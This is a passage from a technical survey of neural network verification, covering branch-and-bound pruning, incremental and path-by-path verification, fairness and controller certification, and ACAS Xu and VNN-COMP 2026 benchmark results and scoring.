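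For whole-number values of $z$, the clause that ReLUs $a$ and $b$ cannot both be on is equivalent to $z_a + z_b \le 1$, but only the inequality can lower the bound before either ReLU is fixed. The clause has no effect until the solver fixes one of them on, which forces the other off. Zhou and colleagues point out that a clause in a logical solver can prevent some branches but does not tighten the bounds of subproblems that have not split on its ReLUs.

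In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, NeuralSAT solved 343 of the 690 problems, while the breadth-first baseline solved 276 and greedy Oliva solved 539. These results don't isolate the effect of learned clauses, because NeuralSAT also differs from the others in its bounds, its splitting rule and its use of a random attack at the start.

### Reusing the tree after the network changes

Developers often change a network slightly after verifying it, for example by rounding its weights to save memory. The old proof no longer applies, but its search tree may still be a good plan for a new proof. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee, Misailovic and Singh, 2023) starts the new search from the leaves of the old tree. This is sound if the verifier recomputes all bounds for the new network, because the leaves together cover every input whatever the weights are.

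Suppose that the two-ReLU network changes to $y = 1.1\,\mathrm{ReLU}(a) + \mathrm{ReLU}(b)$, with outputs above 2.5 still unsafe. The old tree had three leaves, and their new bounds are

- 2 where $a$ is off,
- 2.2 where $a$ is on and $b$ is off,
- 2.2 where both are on.

All three leaves are safe, so the new proof takes three bound calculations instead of five. If one had failed, the verifier would have split it further.

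Skipping the inner nodes can save only about half the work, because a binary tree with $k$ leaves has $k - 1$ inner nodes. Ugare and colleagues therefore also remove splits that hardly improved the bound in the old search, and use its results to choose better splits in the new one. They reported that verification was on average 2.4 times faster on MNIST and CIFAR-10 classifiers and 3.8 times faster on the ACAS Xu networks than starting again from the root. The method works best when the change to the network is small, since a large change can make the old splits a poor guide to where the new bounds are loose.

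## Has it worked in tools that execute networks path by path?

Abstract interpretation has worked in these tools on small networks, though it accounts for only part of their success. The verifiers in the previous sections split ReLUs in whatever order seems likely to give the tightest bounds, and their developers rarely describe them as symbolic executors. A path-by-path tool runs the network as a program, from the first layer to the last, and branches at each ReLU that could be either on or off.

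### The precedent in ordinary software

A concolic tester runs a program on a concrete input and records the path condition symbolically. It then negates one part of that condition and uses a solver to find an input that satisfies the result, which sends the next run down a new path. Programs with loops can have an unlimited number of paths, so the tester usually runs out of time before trying them all. In 2016, two groups used static analysis to decide which paths to skip.

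Christakis, Müller and Wüstholz combined Clousot, a static analyser, with Pex, a concolic tester. Clousot takes shortcuts, such as assuming that additions never overflow, so some of its proofs cover only the runs on which the assumptions hold. The combination works in three steps:

1. Clousot records which checks in the program it has proved, and under which assumptions.
2. The method adds code that stops a run as soon as the proofs cover everything that can still happen on it.
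3. Pex tests the modified program. When a run stops early, Pex never sees the branches beyond that point and doesn't explore them.

Suppose a program reads a number $n$ and can overflow only if $n$ is at least 1,000. When $n$ is smaller, the proof holds without any assumption, so the run stops right after the program compares $n$ with 1,000, and Pex skips all the paths that would have followed. The method cut testing time by up to about half compared with combining the two tools without it.

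Daca, Gupta and Henzinger paired a concolic tester with a model checker, which exhaustively explores an abstract version of the program. When the tester fails to reach some branches, the model checker refines its abstraction and proves more paths infeasible, so the tester can ignore them. Average branch coverage rose from 66% to 71%.

In network verification, the corresponding steps are pruning a subproblem because its outputs are safe or because no input reaches it. The software tools produce tests and are not guaranteed to finish. A ReLU network has no loops, so a tool that follows all of its paths will always finish given enough time.

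### Following a single path

Gopinath and colleagues translated each neuron into a loop that sums the weighted inputs, followed by an if-else statement. Their tool, DeepCheck, follows only the path that a given image takes, for two practical reasons. Building the path condition of even one path with a standard concolic method can take a long time. A condition with a single unknown can also strain a general-purpose solver, because the expressions are long even though the mathematics is simple.

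DeepCheck shortens the formulas by doing the algebra during the run. It stores one coefficient per pixel with each neuron's value, and sets those coefficients to zero if the neuron's ReLU is off. At the end of the run, each output score is a linear formula in the pixels.

To look for a one-pixel attack, DeepCheck leaves one pixel as an unknown $x$ and fixes the others. Each ReLU then adds an inequality, either $B + Cx > 0$ or $B + Cx \le 0$, that keeps the new image on the same path as the original. Further inequalities require a different label to score highest and $x$ to be a valid brightness, so any solution is a real counterexample.

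The test network classified handwritten digits with 92% accuracy and had layers of only ten neurons. DeepCheck found one-pixel attacks on all ten test images. The number of vulnerable pixels ranged from one, for the images of a 2, a 3 and a 6, to 47 for the image of a 7. Trying the pixels in order took between 71 and 516 attempts to find the first attack. Ranking them by coefficient times brightness reduced this to at most 21 attempts.

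If DeepCheck finds no attack, another path may still contain one. A complete search would not be large with a single unknown pixel. As the pixel varies, each of the ten ReLUs in the first layer changes state at most once, which divides the pixel's range into at most 11 pieces. The next layer divides each piece into at most 11, so three layers allow at most $11^3 = 1{,}331$ paths. The count rises steeply with the number of unknown pixels, and DeepCheck has no abstraction for discarding many paths at once.

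### Listing the paths before checking any property

In *Neural Network Verification with DSE*, Böing, Howar and colleagues use dynamic symbolic execution (DSE), another name for the concolic method, to follow every feasible path. Their tool extends all partial paths by one layer, then uses a solver to drop those that no input can follow. Each remaining path becomes a separate small verification task, so many processors can work in parallel.

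Dropping infeasible paths early was essential, because a network with 19 ReLUs has 524,288 combinations of active and inactive ReLUs, too many to list in full and check afterwards. Checking after each layer gave the best balance between running time and parallel work.

The list of feasible paths does not depend on the property, so the tool can use it again for the next one. On a network with 38 ReLUs, these were the times for one simple property:

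| Method | Time |
|---|---|
| MathSAT, a solver suited to linear arithmetic, on the whole network | 43 minutes |
| Z3, a general-purpose solver, on the whole network | more than 5 days |
| Path by path: listing the feasible paths | 15 hours |
| Path by path: checking the property on them | 5 minutes 25 seconds |

If every property took equally long, using the path list would take less total time than MathSAT from the 24th property on. Böing and colleagues describe their implementation as very unoptimised, so a better one could reach that point after fewer properties.

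Abstraction would make such a list harder to reuse for other properties. If a verifier prunes a subtree because its outputs are safe for one property, it never determines which paths the subtree contains, and those outputs may be unsafe for another property. Pruning infeasible paths doesn't cause this problem, because a path's feasibility doesn't depend on the property.

### Pushing exact sets through the network

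Geometric path enumeration runs the network on sets of points but introduces no error. Bak, Tran and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Geometric Path Enumeration for Verifying ReLU Neural Networks*, describe it with star sets, which have the form

$$\{\,c + G\alpha \;:\; \alpha \in P\,\}.$$

Here $c$ is a point, $G$ is a matrix, and $P$ is a region defined by linear inequalities. At the start, $c$ is zero, $G$ is the identity matrix and $P$ is the input region, so $\alpha$ is the input. An affine step changes $c$ and $G$ but not $P$. When a ReLU can be on or off, the tool splits the set into two copies. It adds the inequality for "on" to one copy and the inequality for "off" to the other, where it also sets that neuron's value to zero.

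In the two-ReLU network from earlier, $a = x_1 + x_2$, $b = x_1 - x_2$ and $y = \mathrm{ReLU}(a) + \mathrm{ReLU}(b)$. On the path where both ReLUs are on, $P$ is the input square with the extra inequalities $\alpha_1 + \alpha_2 \ge 0$ and $\alpha_1 - \alpha_2 \ge 0$, and the output is $2\alpha_1$. A star set is therefore a path condition together with the affine function the network computes on that path. If a linear program finds an unsafe output in the final set, its solution $\alpha$ is the counterexample.

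Ordinary polytopes would be too slow, because nobody knows an efficient way to apply a general affine step to a list of inequalities in many dimensions. A star set avoids this problem by keeping its inequalities in terms of the inputs. For the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, $G$ has five columns, even though each hidden layer has 50 neurons.

At every ReLU, the tool also has to find out whether the set contains both positive and negative values. This takes a linear program with a star set but only a sum with a zonotope, so a tool can enclose the star in a zonotope and call the solver only if the zonotope contains both signs. Some of Bak and colleagues' speed-ups use zonotopes. This is abstraction, but it doesn't prune the search, because the optimised tool explores the same paths as the original.

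Bak and colleagues tested their changes on 180 problems, covering four safety properties for each of the 45 ACAS Xu networks, with a limit of ten minutes per problem. The original method worked through the network layer by layer, which is close to breadth-first search. Breadth-first search solved about 90 problems and depth-first search about 120. Nearly all the difference came from unsafe networks, where depth-first search often reached a counterexample quickly. With all the optimisations, the tool solved all 180 problems within the limit on a laptop. Bak and colleagues report that no earlier method had done so, and that theirs was often faster than tools that use over-approximation and refinement.

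This success without pruning depends on the small number of inputs. Each ReLU in the first layer cuts the input space along a flat boundary, and $n$ such cuts in $d$ dimensions create at most

$$\sum_{i=0}^{d} \binom{n}{i}$$

pieces. For 50 ReLUs and five inputs, that is about 2.4 million, compared with $2^{50}$, or about $10^{15}$, activation patterns. Later layers cut the pieces further, but Bak and colleagues observe that many practical problems have far fewer paths than the upper bound. With 784 pixels as inputs, the same formula allows all $2^{50}$ patterns in the first layer alone.

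### Trying an over-approximation before each split

Bak's next version, which he presented in *nnenum* (2021), adds pruning. It keeps an exact set for the part of the network that it has already executed and uses abstraction only for the rest:

1. Push the exact set forward until it reaches a ReLU that could be on or off.
2. From there, push an over-approximation through the remaining layers without splitting.
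3. If the over-approximation contains no unsafe output, prune the set.
4. Otherwise, return to the exact set, split it at that ReLU, and repeat the procedure on both parts.

The ReLUs before the current one add no error, and the bound accounts for the whole path condition. But when the over-approximation fails, the tool has spent time on it and still has to split.

Bak found that applying this idea directly made verification slower, because one split led to a cascade of others. It helped only after further optimisations. The optimised tool, nnenum, led the ACAS Xu category of the 2020 verification competition. It can also handle convolutional layers, which image classifiers use. According to Bak's documentation, it does this with a technique called ImageStar, in which the centre of the set and each column of $G$ are images, so ordinary software for running networks can process them.

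*Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (2021) extends path enumeration to checking whether two networks behave alike. In its experiments, a version with over-approximation was sometimes slower than exact analysis, and the paper explains when over-approximation is not worthwhile.

Suppose that exact enumeration ends with $E$ paths and the version with over-approximation ends with $A$ sets, where $A \le E$. Let $t_d$ be the time to push a set to its next split and $t_c$ the time to check a set against the property. A binary tree has about twice as many nodes as leaves. The exact method pushes at every node but checks only at the leaves, so it takes about $E(t_c + 2t_d)$. The other method pushes and checks at every node, which takes about $2A(t_c + t_d)$. It is therefore slower if

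$$E < A \cdot \frac{2(t_c + t_d)}{t_c + 2t_d}.$$

The fraction lies between 1 and 2. If pushing and checking take equally long, it is $4/3$, so abstraction has to remove at least a quarter of the paths to avoid a slowdown. This calculation assumes that the over-approximation takes no time, so in practice abstraction has to remove more.

On the two-ReLU network, pruning saves about as much work as it adds when outputs above 2.5 are unsafe. Exact enumeration takes seven pushes and four checks. Trying the earlier linear bounds first takes five pushes, five checks and three over-approximations, two of which fail. With the threshold at 3.5, one push, one over-approximation and one check are enough.

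Attempts to over-approximate near the root of the tree are the most likely to fail, because most of the network is still ahead. The equivalence study therefore suggests starting with exact splits and switching to over-approximation later. To measure how much better timing could help, the study simulated runs with an oracle, a record computed in advance of how far to push each set before an over-approximation would succeed. A real verifier would have to estimate this. The oracle variant was the fastest, taking 635 seconds for the whole benchmark set.

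### Grouping inputs by activation pattern

Abstraction can also reduce the number of branches before an exact analysis begins. *Perfectly Parallel Fairness Certification of Neural Networks* (Urban, Christakis and colleagues, 2019) uses it this way to check causal fairness. A network is causally fair with respect to an input such as age if changing only that input never changes the network's decision. This property concerns the whole input space, unlike robustness around one image.

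Their example network approves or denies credit based on the amount requested and the applicant's age, both scaled to between 0 and 1. It has four ReLUs, so an exact analysis would have to cover up to 16 activation patterns. A fast forward analysis with intervals first cuts the input space into regions. It keeps a region if at most two ReLUs are unstable there, and it never cuts a region to a width below 0.25.

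| Credit amount | Result of the forward analysis | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | no ReLU is stable | cut in half |
| 0 to 0.5 | three ReLUs are always on | keep |
| 0.5 to 1 | no ReLU is stable | cut in half |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | two ReLUs are always on | keep |
| 0.75 to 1 | more than two are unstable | set aside, too narrow to cut |

The analysis splits the input space only by credit amount. The property compares applicants who differ in age, so each region has to include applicants of all ages. If only one decision is possible in a region, that region is fair and needs no further work.

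The two ReLUs that are always on between 0.5 and 0.75 are also always on between 0 and 0.5. Urban and colleagues therefore group the two regions and analyse them together, which leaves two unstable ReLUs and four patterns instead of 16. This second analysis uses polyhedra, which are slow but precise, to work backwards from each decision to the inputs that lead to it. It then removes age from the description of those inputs. If an amount appears under both "approved" and "denied", two applicants who request that amount can receive different decisions because of their age.

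In the example, the network is fair for amounts below 0.54 and biased between 0.54 and 0.75. The analysis is inconclusive for the remaining quarter of the input space. A loose bound thus reduces the share of inputs that the tool, Libra, can analyse, but the results for other regions remain valid. A user with more time can allow more unstable ReLUs or narrower regions, though each extra unstable ReLU can double the number of patterns in the backward analysis. Libra can analyse different groups in parallel because they are independent. According to Urban and colleagues, earlier work that gave definite guarantees used other definitions of fairness and had handled only networks with two hidden neurons.

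### Programs that call networks

A network usually runs inside a larger program that has its own branches and loops. *Automated Safety Verification of Programs Invoking Neural Networks* (Christakis, Eniser and colleagues, 2021) presents an analysis of such programs. Its test case, Racetrack, is a simulated vehicle on a grid. In each step, about 400 lines of C code call a network to choose the vehicle's acceleration and then move the vehicle. The network has 14 inputs and 64 neurons per hidden layer. The property to verify is that the vehicle reaches the goal within 50 steps without hitting an obstacle.

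In a noisy version, the program may ignore the network in any step and leave the speed unchanged. This alone allows up to $2^{50}$ sequences of choices from one starting position, too many to follow separately. The analysis instead merges them into sets:

1. An analyser for ordinary programs works out which values the network's inputs can have at the call.
2. A network analyser takes these values as its input region and over-approximates the outputs.
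3. The program analyser continues with those outputs, and the exchange repeats in later steps of the loop.

Analysing the program and the network separately doesn't work here. If the program analyser treats every network output as possible, it has to allow for every acceleration, and even at its most precise setting it cannot prove that the vehicle avoids a crash. The network analyser, run without information about the program, has to consider inputs that never occur.

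Information can also be lost when the analysers exchange results. Suppose the network can return only moves 1 and 7. An interval would store this as all moves from 1 to 7, and one of the five extra moves might lead to a crash. Christakis and colleagues therefore used a domain that can store unions of boxes. They also had to read fixed tables, such as the map, entry by entry, because the usual abstractions of arrays were too coarse.

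The analysis proved the property for the vast majority of starting positions on three maps, with the noise switched off within three cells of an obstacle. Racetrack is much simpler than real driving, and the C code uses only whole numbers. Still, the result shows that bounds on a network can be tight enough to support a proof about the surrounding program, even though it calls the network repeatedly.

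### Keeping the tree, giving up the order

Later work has used complete path trees mainly to understand and compare networks. In *Towards Rigorous Understanding of Neural Networks via Semantics-preserving Transformations*, Schlüter, Nolte and colleagues (2023) store the tree as a decision diagram and do arithmetic with it. To subtract one network from another, they attach a copy of the second tree to every leaf of the first and subtract the affine functions at the new leaves. The result shows exactly where the networks differ by more than a chosen amount. Two trees with 13 leaves each would give up to 169 leaves before infeasible paths are removed. Schlüter and colleagues say that images of digits require special measures to keep the trees manageable.

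Schlüter and Nolte also define partial trees for networks whose full tree is too large. Each unfinished leaf stores the affine function computed so far and the number of the next program statement. A user can extend only the paths of interest and leave the rest of the network as a black box. nnenum divides the network in the same way and covers the unexecuted part with an over-approximation.

Newer verification tools, such as PyRAT and Swisa and Katz's version of Marabou, still search a tree of ReLU cases, but they don't have to split the ReLUs in program order. A tool that relies on exact sets does, because it has to fix the case of every ReLU in one layer before it can compute the exact set that enters the next.

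In the deeper network from the previous section, for example, it would have to split first on the ReLU with input $a$, the least useful of the three choices.

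## How much has been verified this way?

The ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks have the longest record, because researchers have tested verifiers on the same 45 networks and ten properties since 2017. Each network has 300 ReLUs and about 13,000 parameters. Checks that took hours or days in 2017 now take seconds.

### ACAS Xu from 2017 to 2026

Katz and colleagues ran Reluplex on 171 queries, each about one property of one network. It solved 166 in a total of just over ten days and timed out on the other five. Almost half of that time went to the first property, which limits the score of "clear of conflict" when the intruder is far away and much slower. Proving it for 41 networks took 110 hours and about 1.5 million splits, or 37,000 per network.

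That number is tiny next to the $2^{300}$ possible activation patterns. The longest chain of nested splits on this property averaged 47. Katz and colleagues often found that after they had split about 10% of the ReLUs, tighter bounds settled all the others. Bounds therefore already did much of the pruning, even in a tool built around a linear-programming solver.

ReluVal replaced the solver with symbolic intervals and split the input region wherever the bounds were too loose. Shiqi Wang, Kexin Pei and colleagues reported in *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (2018) that it was on average 200 times faster than Reluplex. Within four hours on an eight-core machine, it settled a property that Reluplex had not settled in more than five days. Neurify, from the same group and year, used tighter bounds and split on ReLUs. The group reported that it could check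 networks ten times larger than earlier tools could.

The most recent figures come from VNN-COMP, an annual competition for neural network verifiers. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report results on 186 ACAS Xu questions with a limit of 116 seconds each. Three tools, α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and Vibecheck, answered all of them. Here are PyRAT's times for five of the properties beside those of Reluplex:

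| Property | Reluplex, 2017 | PyRAT, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (distant, slower intruder) | 41 proved in 110 hours, 4 timeouts | 45 proved in 73 seconds |
| 3 (intruder ahead and closing) | 42 proved in 7.8 hours | 42 proved in 51 seconds, 3 violated |
| 6 (one network) | proved in 50 hours | proved in 10 seconds |
| 7 (one network) | timeout | violated, 1.8 seconds |
| 9 (one network) | proved in 28 hours | proved in 2 seconds |

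PyRAT's times leave out about 7.5 seconds of start-up per run, and PyRAT had a GPU and 32 processor cores, so better algorithms account for only part of the difference.

Two rows also fill gaps in the 2017 results. The competition checks property 3 on all 45 networks, and the property fails on the three that Katz and colleagues left out. Property 7 requires that the network never advise a strong turn when the two aircraft are far apart in height. Reluplex could not finish checking this property, which is false. In 2026, α,β-CROWN found a counterexample in 0.37 seconds.

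Some of the questions are still hard for many tools. Eight of the 13 tools gave no answer for property 2 on one of the networks. The other five were α,β-CROWN, which took 12.9 seconds, NeuralSAT (43 seconds), nnenum (67 seconds), PyRAT and Vibecheck. Property 2 requires that "clear of conflict" is never the worst-scoring advisory when the intruder is distant and slow. Most of the networks violate it, but Katz and colleagues report that this was later judged acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory.

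### How the competition keeps score

A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer. A timeout or "unknown" scores nothing. Suppose that a tool runs out of time and guesses "safe", and that the guess is right with probability $p$. It can expect to gain

$$10p - 150(1 - p)$$

points, which is positive only if $p$ is above 93.75%.

If two tools give conflicting results, the one that reports a violation has to produce a counterexample, which the organisers run through the network. The best tool on each benchmark (a set of related questions) gets a score of 100 and the others get a proportional share, so every benchmark counts equally in the total. Speed affects the score only if a tool misses the time limit.

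The penalty affected the 2026 ranking. On a benchmark of sentence classifiers, NeuralSAT gave 963 correct answers and 86 that counted as wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Its points came to $9{,}630 - 12{,}900 = -3{,}270$, and its score for the benchmark was 0. If it had answered "unknown" in those 86 cases, it would have scored 89 and finished just ahead of PyRAT in third place.

The 2025 edition had 8 teams, 16 benchmarks in the regular track and 9 in the extended track, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. In both years, the best tools combined linear bound propagation on a GPU with branch and bound. The regular track of 2026 had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 questions, so the highest possible score was 2,400. These are the results of the top four tools and of SuperSimple, which finished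 ninth:

| Tool | Score | Proofs | Counterexamples | Main bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344 | 1,982 | 1,182 | linear bounds, cutting planes |
| Vibecheck | 2,279 | 1,947 | 1,161 | linear bounds, zonotopes, star sets |
| PyRAT | 1,814 | 1,586 | 1,093 | zonotopes |
| NeuralSAT | 1,726 | 1,639 | 998 | abstraction, with learned clauses |
| SuperSimple | 665 | 544 | 1,007 | linear bounds, no splitting |

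The top four all prune a search tree with abstract bounds. Vibecheck was new in 2026. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak, the developer of nnenum, built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming assistant.

Comparing SuperSimple with α,β-CROWN gives a rough idea of what the search adds. SuperSimple attacks the network, computes CROWN and α-CROWN bounds once for the whole input region, and answers "unknown" if neither the attack nor the bounds settle the question. It found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only 27% as many proofs.

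The gap between SuperSimple and α,β-CROWN varied widely between benchmarks. On malware classifiers, SuperSimple proved 120 properties and α,β-CROWN 121, so the search was hardly needed. On ACAS Xu, they proved 54 and 139. On classifiers with 100 image categories, they proved 0 and 127, partly because the designers of that benchmark had removed every image that plain CROWN could prove. Some of the overall difference arose because SuperSimple ran without a GPU and had no results on several benchmarks.

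### Where proofs are still missing

α,β-CROWN answered every question on 13 of the 24 regular benchmarks and more than 90% on another five. These are its results on the remaining six:

| Benchmark | Proofs | Counterexamples | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers trained for provable robustness | 27 | 11 | 22 |
| Small vision transformers | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0 | 36 | 9 |
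| Classifiers with 100 image categories | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Fully connected image classifiers, short time limit | 25 | 127 | 28 |
| Classifier with 200 image categories | 139 | 38 | 23 |

The traffic-sign networks use weights of $+1$ and $-1$ and a sign function in place of ReLUs, and no tool proved any property of them. On the vision transformers, a tool called ACT reported proving all 200 properties. However, the designers had removed the images on which attacks succeeded, so the organisers had few ways to catch a wrong "safe" answer.

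The 139 proofs for 200 categories are close to the 140 BICCOS reached on a similar benchmark in 2024. The images and time limits may differ, but the figures do not suggest rapid progress on this kind of problem.

The first row comes from a larger experiment in which Konstantin Kaulen, who proposed the benchmark, ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each of six networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The radius in the table is the largest change allowed to each colour value, where colour values range from 0 to 1.

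| Images and radius | Network | Classified correctly | Proved robust | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

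In the first two rows, the wide network is more accurate than the standard one but was proved robust on fewer images. The verifier's results don't establish which is more robust. If every image that timed out were robust, the wide network would be robust on 74.6% of the images and the standard one on 72.6%. At 1,000 seconds each, the timeouts for all six networks add up to about 35 days of computing.

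For the competition, Kaulen chose ten images per network, including three on which verification had timed out. α,β-CROWN could therefore already answer at most 42 of the 60 questions within 1,000 seconds, and it answered 38.

### The largest network with a proof

VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, is the largest network in the 2026 competition. Each input photograph has 150,528 values. The benchmark has 18 properties to verify, with input regions ranging from changes to a single pixel to changes to every input value. α,β-CROWN proved all 18, Vibecheck 16, and PyRAT and NeuralSAT 15 each. The time limit averaged 20 minutes per property.

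The search has to deal only with the ReLUs that are unstable on the given region, so proofs do not get harder in proportion to a network's size. VGG16 has about 10,000 times as many parameters as an ACAS Xu network, but if only 20 of its ReLUs are unstable, there are at most about a million activation patterns, however many stable ReLUs it has. A network of 300 ReLUs with 100 unstable ones can have up to about $10^{30}$.

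Katz and colleagues measured the effect of the region's size on a single ACAS Xu network. They took one input and asked whether the advisory stays the same when each input value may change by up to $\delta$. It did for all five values of $\delta$, but the proofs took very different times:

| $\delta$ | 0.01 | 0.025 | 0.05 | 0.075 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds | 6 | 221 | 1,331 | 4,344 | 14,560 |

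A radius ten times larger made the proof take about 2,400 times as long.

A large network with a tiny region can therefore be easier to verify than a small network with a large region. In another benchmark, networks with up to 7.4 million parameters recognise objects in a room while the camera moves by tiny amounts, such as a hundredth of a millimetre. α,β-CROWN settled 99 of the 100 questions. The vision transformers have at most 76,000 parameters, yet α,β-CROWN left 77 of 200 questions unsettled. They also contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLUs, so the benchmarks differ in more than size and radius.

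Training also affects how often verification times out. In Kaulen's experiment, the standard CIFAR-10 network for radius 8/255 had far fewer timeouts than the one for 2/255, although each colour value could change four times as much. The 8/255 network was trained for the larger radius and classified only 57% of the images correctly, compared with 84% for the 2/255 network.

The number of inputs also helps explain some results on large networks. One benchmark includes networks with up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs, and five tools solved all 32 of its questions.

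### Neural controllers

Most of the image benchmarks concern a single decision, but a controller makes a sequence of decisions, each of which affects the situation for the next. A designer may want to prove that the controlled system is stable, meaning that it returns to a target state from anywhere in some region.

A Lyapunov function reduces this to a question about one step. It assigns a number $V(x)$ to each state $x$, which is zero at the target and positive elsewhere. If the controller and the physics take the system from $x$ to $x'$, the main condition is

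$$V(x') < V(x)$$

for every state in the region other than the target. The system then keeps moving to states with lower values. If the region consists of all states with $V(x)$ below some limit $c$, the system can't leave it either, since that would require $V$ to rise. One proof about a single step thus covers runs of any length.

The 2026 competition has a benchmark of this kind that models a quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) moving in a vertical plane. Its designers trained a neural controller together with a neural Lyapunov function $V$. They also trained a small ReLU network to imitate the quadrotor's motion, so that the controller, the Lyapunov function and the physics could be combined into one ReLU network. It has six inputs and 275 parameters. Each of the 80 questions concerns a ring of states, $c_1 < V(x) < c_2$.

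α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck answered all 80, with 68 proofs and 12 counterexamples. The limit averaged 27 seconds per question. No other tool proved any of the properties, though NNV found nine counterexamples and PyRAT found eight. The rings make the task easier than certifying a whole region at once, as in Zhou and colleagues' much longer quadrotor runs.

The proofs apply to the network that imitates the quadrotor. To extend them to the real aircraft, an engineer would also have to bound the difference between the two.

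Another benchmark checks safety certificates for control tasks with two to six state variables. A certificate describes a set of safe states that the system should never leave. Here the input region is the entire bounded state space instead of a small neighbourhood of one state. α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and NeuralSAT answered all 12 questions, with six proofs and six counterexamples.

Some questions about controllers involve more than one step. ARCH-COMP, a related competition, has a category for tracking how a controller and its surroundings behave over time. Sasaki and colleagues (2026) describe it as complementary to VNN-COMP, which focuses on the network alone.

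### How far the rankings can be trusted

The teams that enter tools strongly influence what the competition tests. They vote on the benchmarks, and a benchmark enters the regular track if at least half of the teams vote for it. At least 13 of the 24 regular benchmarks in 2026 came from groups that also entered a tool, and seven of these came from the α,β-CROWN team.

α,β-CROWN would still have won without its team's seven benchmarks. It had the best or joint-best result on each of the other 17, so it would have scored 1,700 out of 1,700. Vibecheck would have scored about 1,632, PyRAT 1,433 and NeuralSAT 1,373. The order would be the same, but α,β-CROWN's lead over PyRAT would shrink from 22% of the available points to 16%.

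Developers also know the kinds of problem in advance and tune their tools to them. In 2025, the organisers fixed the benchmarks on 21 June and the tools were due on 14 July, according to the VNN-COMP website. The final test questions stayed secret until the teams had chosen their settings, so teams could prepare for a family of problems but not for individual ones. NNV's developers choose a different sequence of methods for each benchmark, while NeuralSAT's developers say their tool needs no tuning. A user with a new network may not get the performance that an expert can get after weeks of preparation.

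In *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification* (2024), Matthias König, Annelot Bosman and colleagues tested several CPU and GPU verifiers on robustness questions about 79 networks. Different verifiers did best on different problems, so a portfolio, which runs several verifiers or picks one for each problem, could solve more than any single verifier.

The 2026 competition shows smaller differences of this kind. On one easy ACAS Xu question, nnenum finished in 0.02 seconds and α,β-CROWN in 0.28, but on the hard question described earlier, nnenum took five times as long as α,β-CROWN. On one of the classifiers trained for provable robustness, Vibecheck found a counterexample in 4.2 seconds, while α,β-CROWN gave no answer. But α,β-CROWN answered 94% of the regular questions, so a portfolio could add at most the remaining 6%. The Leiden result may still hold for networks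 that no developer has prepared for.

Hardware affects the rankings too. Each team could choose among three cloud machines of equal cost. Two had a GPU, and the third had 64 processor cores but no GPU. nnenum ran on the third, so its eleventh place can't be attributed to the quality of its bounds alone.

The percentages also don't show how often networks are robust in general. The designers of three image benchmarks removed the images that simple bounds could prove robust, and for the vision transformers they also removed those that attacks could break. This makes the benchmarks better at separating strong tools from weak ones, but the remaining images are not a fair sample. Comparisons between years are uncertain for similar reasons, and Ladner and colleagues propose adding benchmarks to track progress from year to year.

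Finally, the competition counts correct answers, and a correct "safe" doesn't always come with a proof. SobolBox samples a network's outputs, searches for extreme values, and reports "safe" if the range it has found contains no violation. Its developer says that these verdicts are unsound. Even so, it earned full marks on two benchmarks and gave 115 correct "safe" answers on ACAS Xu.

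## Why does pruning fail on some networks, and can it reach large models?

Pruning fails when the over-approximation of a safe subproblem contains unsafe outputs that the network cannot produce. With looser bounds, the verifier has to search deeper before it can prune anything, and each extra level can double the number of subproblems.

### How the error builds up

The upper line for an unstable ReLU is furthest from the ReLU's graph at an input of zero, where the gap is

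$$\frac{u\,|l|}{u-l}.$$

The gap is 0.5 for an input range of $[-1, 1]$ and 1 for $[-2, 2]$, so doubling the width of the input region can double the error. A wider region also makes more ReLUs unstable. A ReLU whose input range is $[0.5, 1.5]$ needs no relaxation, but if a wider region expands that range to $[-0.5, 2.5]$, the gap is about 0.42.

Depth makes the problem worse because an error in one layer widens the ranges in the next, where more ReLUs become unstable and the gaps get larger. Intervals lose precision even if every ReLU is on. Suppose each layer turns $(x_1, x_2)$ into $(x_1 + x_2,\ x_1 - x_2)$, with constants added to keep the ReLUs on. Apart from the constants, two such layers return $(2x_1, 2x_2)$, so the true ranges double every two layers, while the intervals double at every layer and are 1,024 times too wide after 20 layers. Linear bounds are exact here because they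 lose precision only at unstable ReLUs.

Wide layers can loosen the bounds because a neuron that adds up many earlier neurons also adds up their errors. If it adds 100 ReLU outputs with weights of 0.1, and each upper line is too high by 0.5, its upper bound can be too high by 5. This calculation treats all 100 errors as largest at the same input, which may be impossible.

Tang (2022), in *On the tightness of linear relaxation based robustness certification methods*, analyses relaxations with two parallel lines and concludes that their tightness can depend heavily on the trained weights. Network size alone therefore does not determine the error.

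Sometimes the first bounds are so loose that splitting achieves nothing within the time limit. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tested digit classifiers that use the sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped function, in place of ReLUs. On a network with six layers of 100 neurons, splitting raised the number of images proved robust from 62 to 71 out of 100. On a network with nine layers of the same size, the verifier proved 62 with or without splitting, although attacks had found counterexamples for only eight images. Shi and colleagues suggest that the initial bounds were too loose, possibly because these networks were not trained for robustness.

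### Limits that tighter relaxations cannot remove

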